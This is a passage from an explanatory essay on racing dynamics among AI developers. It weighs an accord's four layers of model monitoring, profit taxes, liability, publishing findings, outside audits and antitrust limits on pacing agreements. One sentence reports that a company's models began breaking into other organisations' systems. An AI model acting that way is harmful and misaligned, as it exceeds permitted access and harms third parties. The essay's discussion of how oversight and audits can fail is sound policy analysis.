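If the company slows down alone, it doubles its rivals' expected value and loses about a fifth of its own. It would be far better off under a common rule, so even a greedy company might ask for one. A voluntary promise to keep the common pace would probably collapse, because any company would gain by breaking it.

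Amodei thinks one company's example can achieve more than this. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Gan's model leaves out such effects, which may well spread cheap practices such as publishing risk reports. But a company is less likely to give up a $300 billion prize to please job applicants. Amodei also admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

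### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
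2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted several of its practices. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Sacks praises the companies for "accepting responsibility".

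Under Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because it does not limit speed. Spending more on capability research would improve a company's odds of winning the prize as much as before, and the company would still bear only a third of the danger it adds. The audits could make each company's work safer, but in the model companies respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit. If the four layers became law, they would be binding, but each company could still choose its own speed.

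Gan does not try to measure how well the audits would work. The two internal layers depend on executives listening, and Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The accord also does not require companies to publish their audit results, so a careful company may never learn that its rivals are being careful too.

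### Sharing the gains

Other measures would change what a company gains from speed without limiting speed itself. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, addresses the reward (premise 1) by having a developer sign a binding promise, years in advance, to hand over part of any profit above an enormous threshold. A threshold of 1 percent of world output would be more than $1 trillion a year. No developer's profit is close to that, so the clause would not change what a company earns by winning the next few releases.

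The main weakness of a winning company's pledge to donate money is that it calms a race only if the losing companies value the causes that receive the money, as Bova and colleagues found. The pledge would make control less concentrated only if people outside the winning company chose those causes.

A flat tax on AI profits has a similar problem. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger depends on the share of the winner's reward that losers miss. If first place is worth $100 billion and any other place $20 billion, losers miss 80 percent. A flat 50 percent tax leaves $50 billion and $10 billion, so losers still miss 80 percent and the companies race just as hard. A 75 percent tax on only the profits above $20 billion leaves $40 billion and $20 billion, so losers miss 50 percent. With four teams and a maximum capability μ of 1, this tax lowers the chance of disaster from 69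 to 50 percent.

Even a flat tax would help somewhat if executives also cared about things that can't be taxed, such as their own lives. The usual objection is that companies would move their profits abroad or invest less in useful research. Taxes also take some of founders' money without reducing their voting power.

Public ownership is another way to spread the gains. If a public fund owned 10 percent of every developer, founders would be poorer by the same proportion whether they won or lost, so they would have as much reason to race as before. A fund with voting rights could do more, because it would own part of every competitor and so have little stake in which one won, but would lose heavily in a catastrophe that destroyed them all. The objection is that whoever appointed the fund's managers would gain power over the whole industry, which could leave control more concentrated than it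 is now.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a government-sponsored AI project that puts safety before speed, according to the University of Chicago. Such a project could lead private competitors to be more careful, but it would also give one government its own advanced AI system.

In June Anthropic proposed capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These measures could help people who lose their jobs to AI, but they would barely change how much more a developer gains by coming first in the race than by coming second.

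### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability can make companies count harm they otherwise ignore (premise 3). In the earlier example, a company worth $200 billion released a model a month early to earn $1 billion, because the added 0.4 percent chance of disaster would cost it only $0.8 billion on average. If the law made the company carry $500 billion of insurance, a fair premium for the added risk would be $2 billion, so the company would wait.

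The objection is that nobody could sell such a policy, because the sum is far more than insurers worldwide have ever paid out for natural disasters in a single year. A government could guarantee the insurance, but then taxpayers would bear the risk again unless it charged a high enough premium. The worst disasters would also leave nobody to sue.

The effect of liability also depends on what a victim has to prove. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, as under existing law. If all the leading developers test for two weeks, a court may well accept two weeks as reasonable, and a company that races along with the others would pay nothing. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was. That would discourage haste more, but it would also cost Anthropic more. Mowshowitz calls liability "a vital tool" but agrees with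 Amodei that it isn't enough alone.

Liability reduces concentration of control somewhat, because a court can overrule a founder with a majority of the votes. Compulsory insurance could increase concentration by driving out small developers that can't afford it.

### Publishing findings at once

In Gan's model, immediate publication of all capability findings slows the companies to the pace of the common rule, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. If the prize were simply awarded by lottery, the contest would end, but the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent because each company would still count only a third of the danger it adds.

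The result depends on companies publishing everything immediately. If they published three months late, one company could build a three-month lead over two evenly matched rivals, which would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 38 percent. Companies would also have a strong reason to keep their best findings private, and an inspector can't easily demand a discovery that nobody outside the company knows about.

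Publishing findings would probably reduce concentration of control more than any other measure here, since no company could keep the best methods for itself. The main objection is that it would also help foreign rivals and criminals who aren't bound by any common rule, including some who would ignore the danger. Publishing findings is different from publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone run the finished model without the skill or the computers needed to train it.

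### Outside audit

Auditors who work inside a company can find progress that it hides from its rivals. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's staff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster detection usually makes a slower pace easier to sustain, but only if the rivals learn what the auditors found.

The main objection is that evaluators may not be independent. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by collecting a fee from every developer and choosing the evaluators itself.

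Auditors could also enforce a limit on risk. AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring companies to keep the existential risk they create below 1 percent per month. If three companies each ran a separate 1 percent risk every month, the total risk would reach about 42 percent after 18 months. A regulator would therefore need to limit the total as well, and assessors would have to estimate small risks much more precisely than anyone can now.

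Audits take some control from founders and give it to evaluators and officials. This spreads control if several independent organisations do the audits, but if one agency does them all, it learns every company's secrets.

### Agreements under antitrust law

The companies could also try to agree among themselves, but American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

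Agreements on safety are usually easier to defend under antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, shared accident reports and common standards among the possible forms of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without either having to sell less. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting.

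An agreement on pace is much riskier. If two developers promise to hold back their next models for six months, customers wait longer for a better product and both companies face less pressure to improve. A court could see this as a restriction of output, and good motives might not protect the agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

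Felstead argues that fear of a lawsuit can deter even lawful cooperation, and proposes new laws and official guidance to protect it. But people who meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices, or write standards that newcomers can't meet. A broad exemption would therefore concentrate control further by letting a few companies plan the industry's future together. A narrower one could require an agency to approve each agreement and publish its terms.

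Congress could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. American law also lets competitors lobby together for such a law, even if it would hurt their rivals. Amodei had the legal risk of private agreements in mind when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". Because such agreements might be illegal, a company's request for a government limit is weaker evidence of regulatory capture than it looks.

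A legal limit would shift some control over AI from the founders to the government. Officials could make companies they dislike wait longer than others, so the law would need fixed criteria and a right of appeal to the courts. It would also need audits, because a company that secretly worked at full speed while the others waited would gain a larger lead than it could in an open race.
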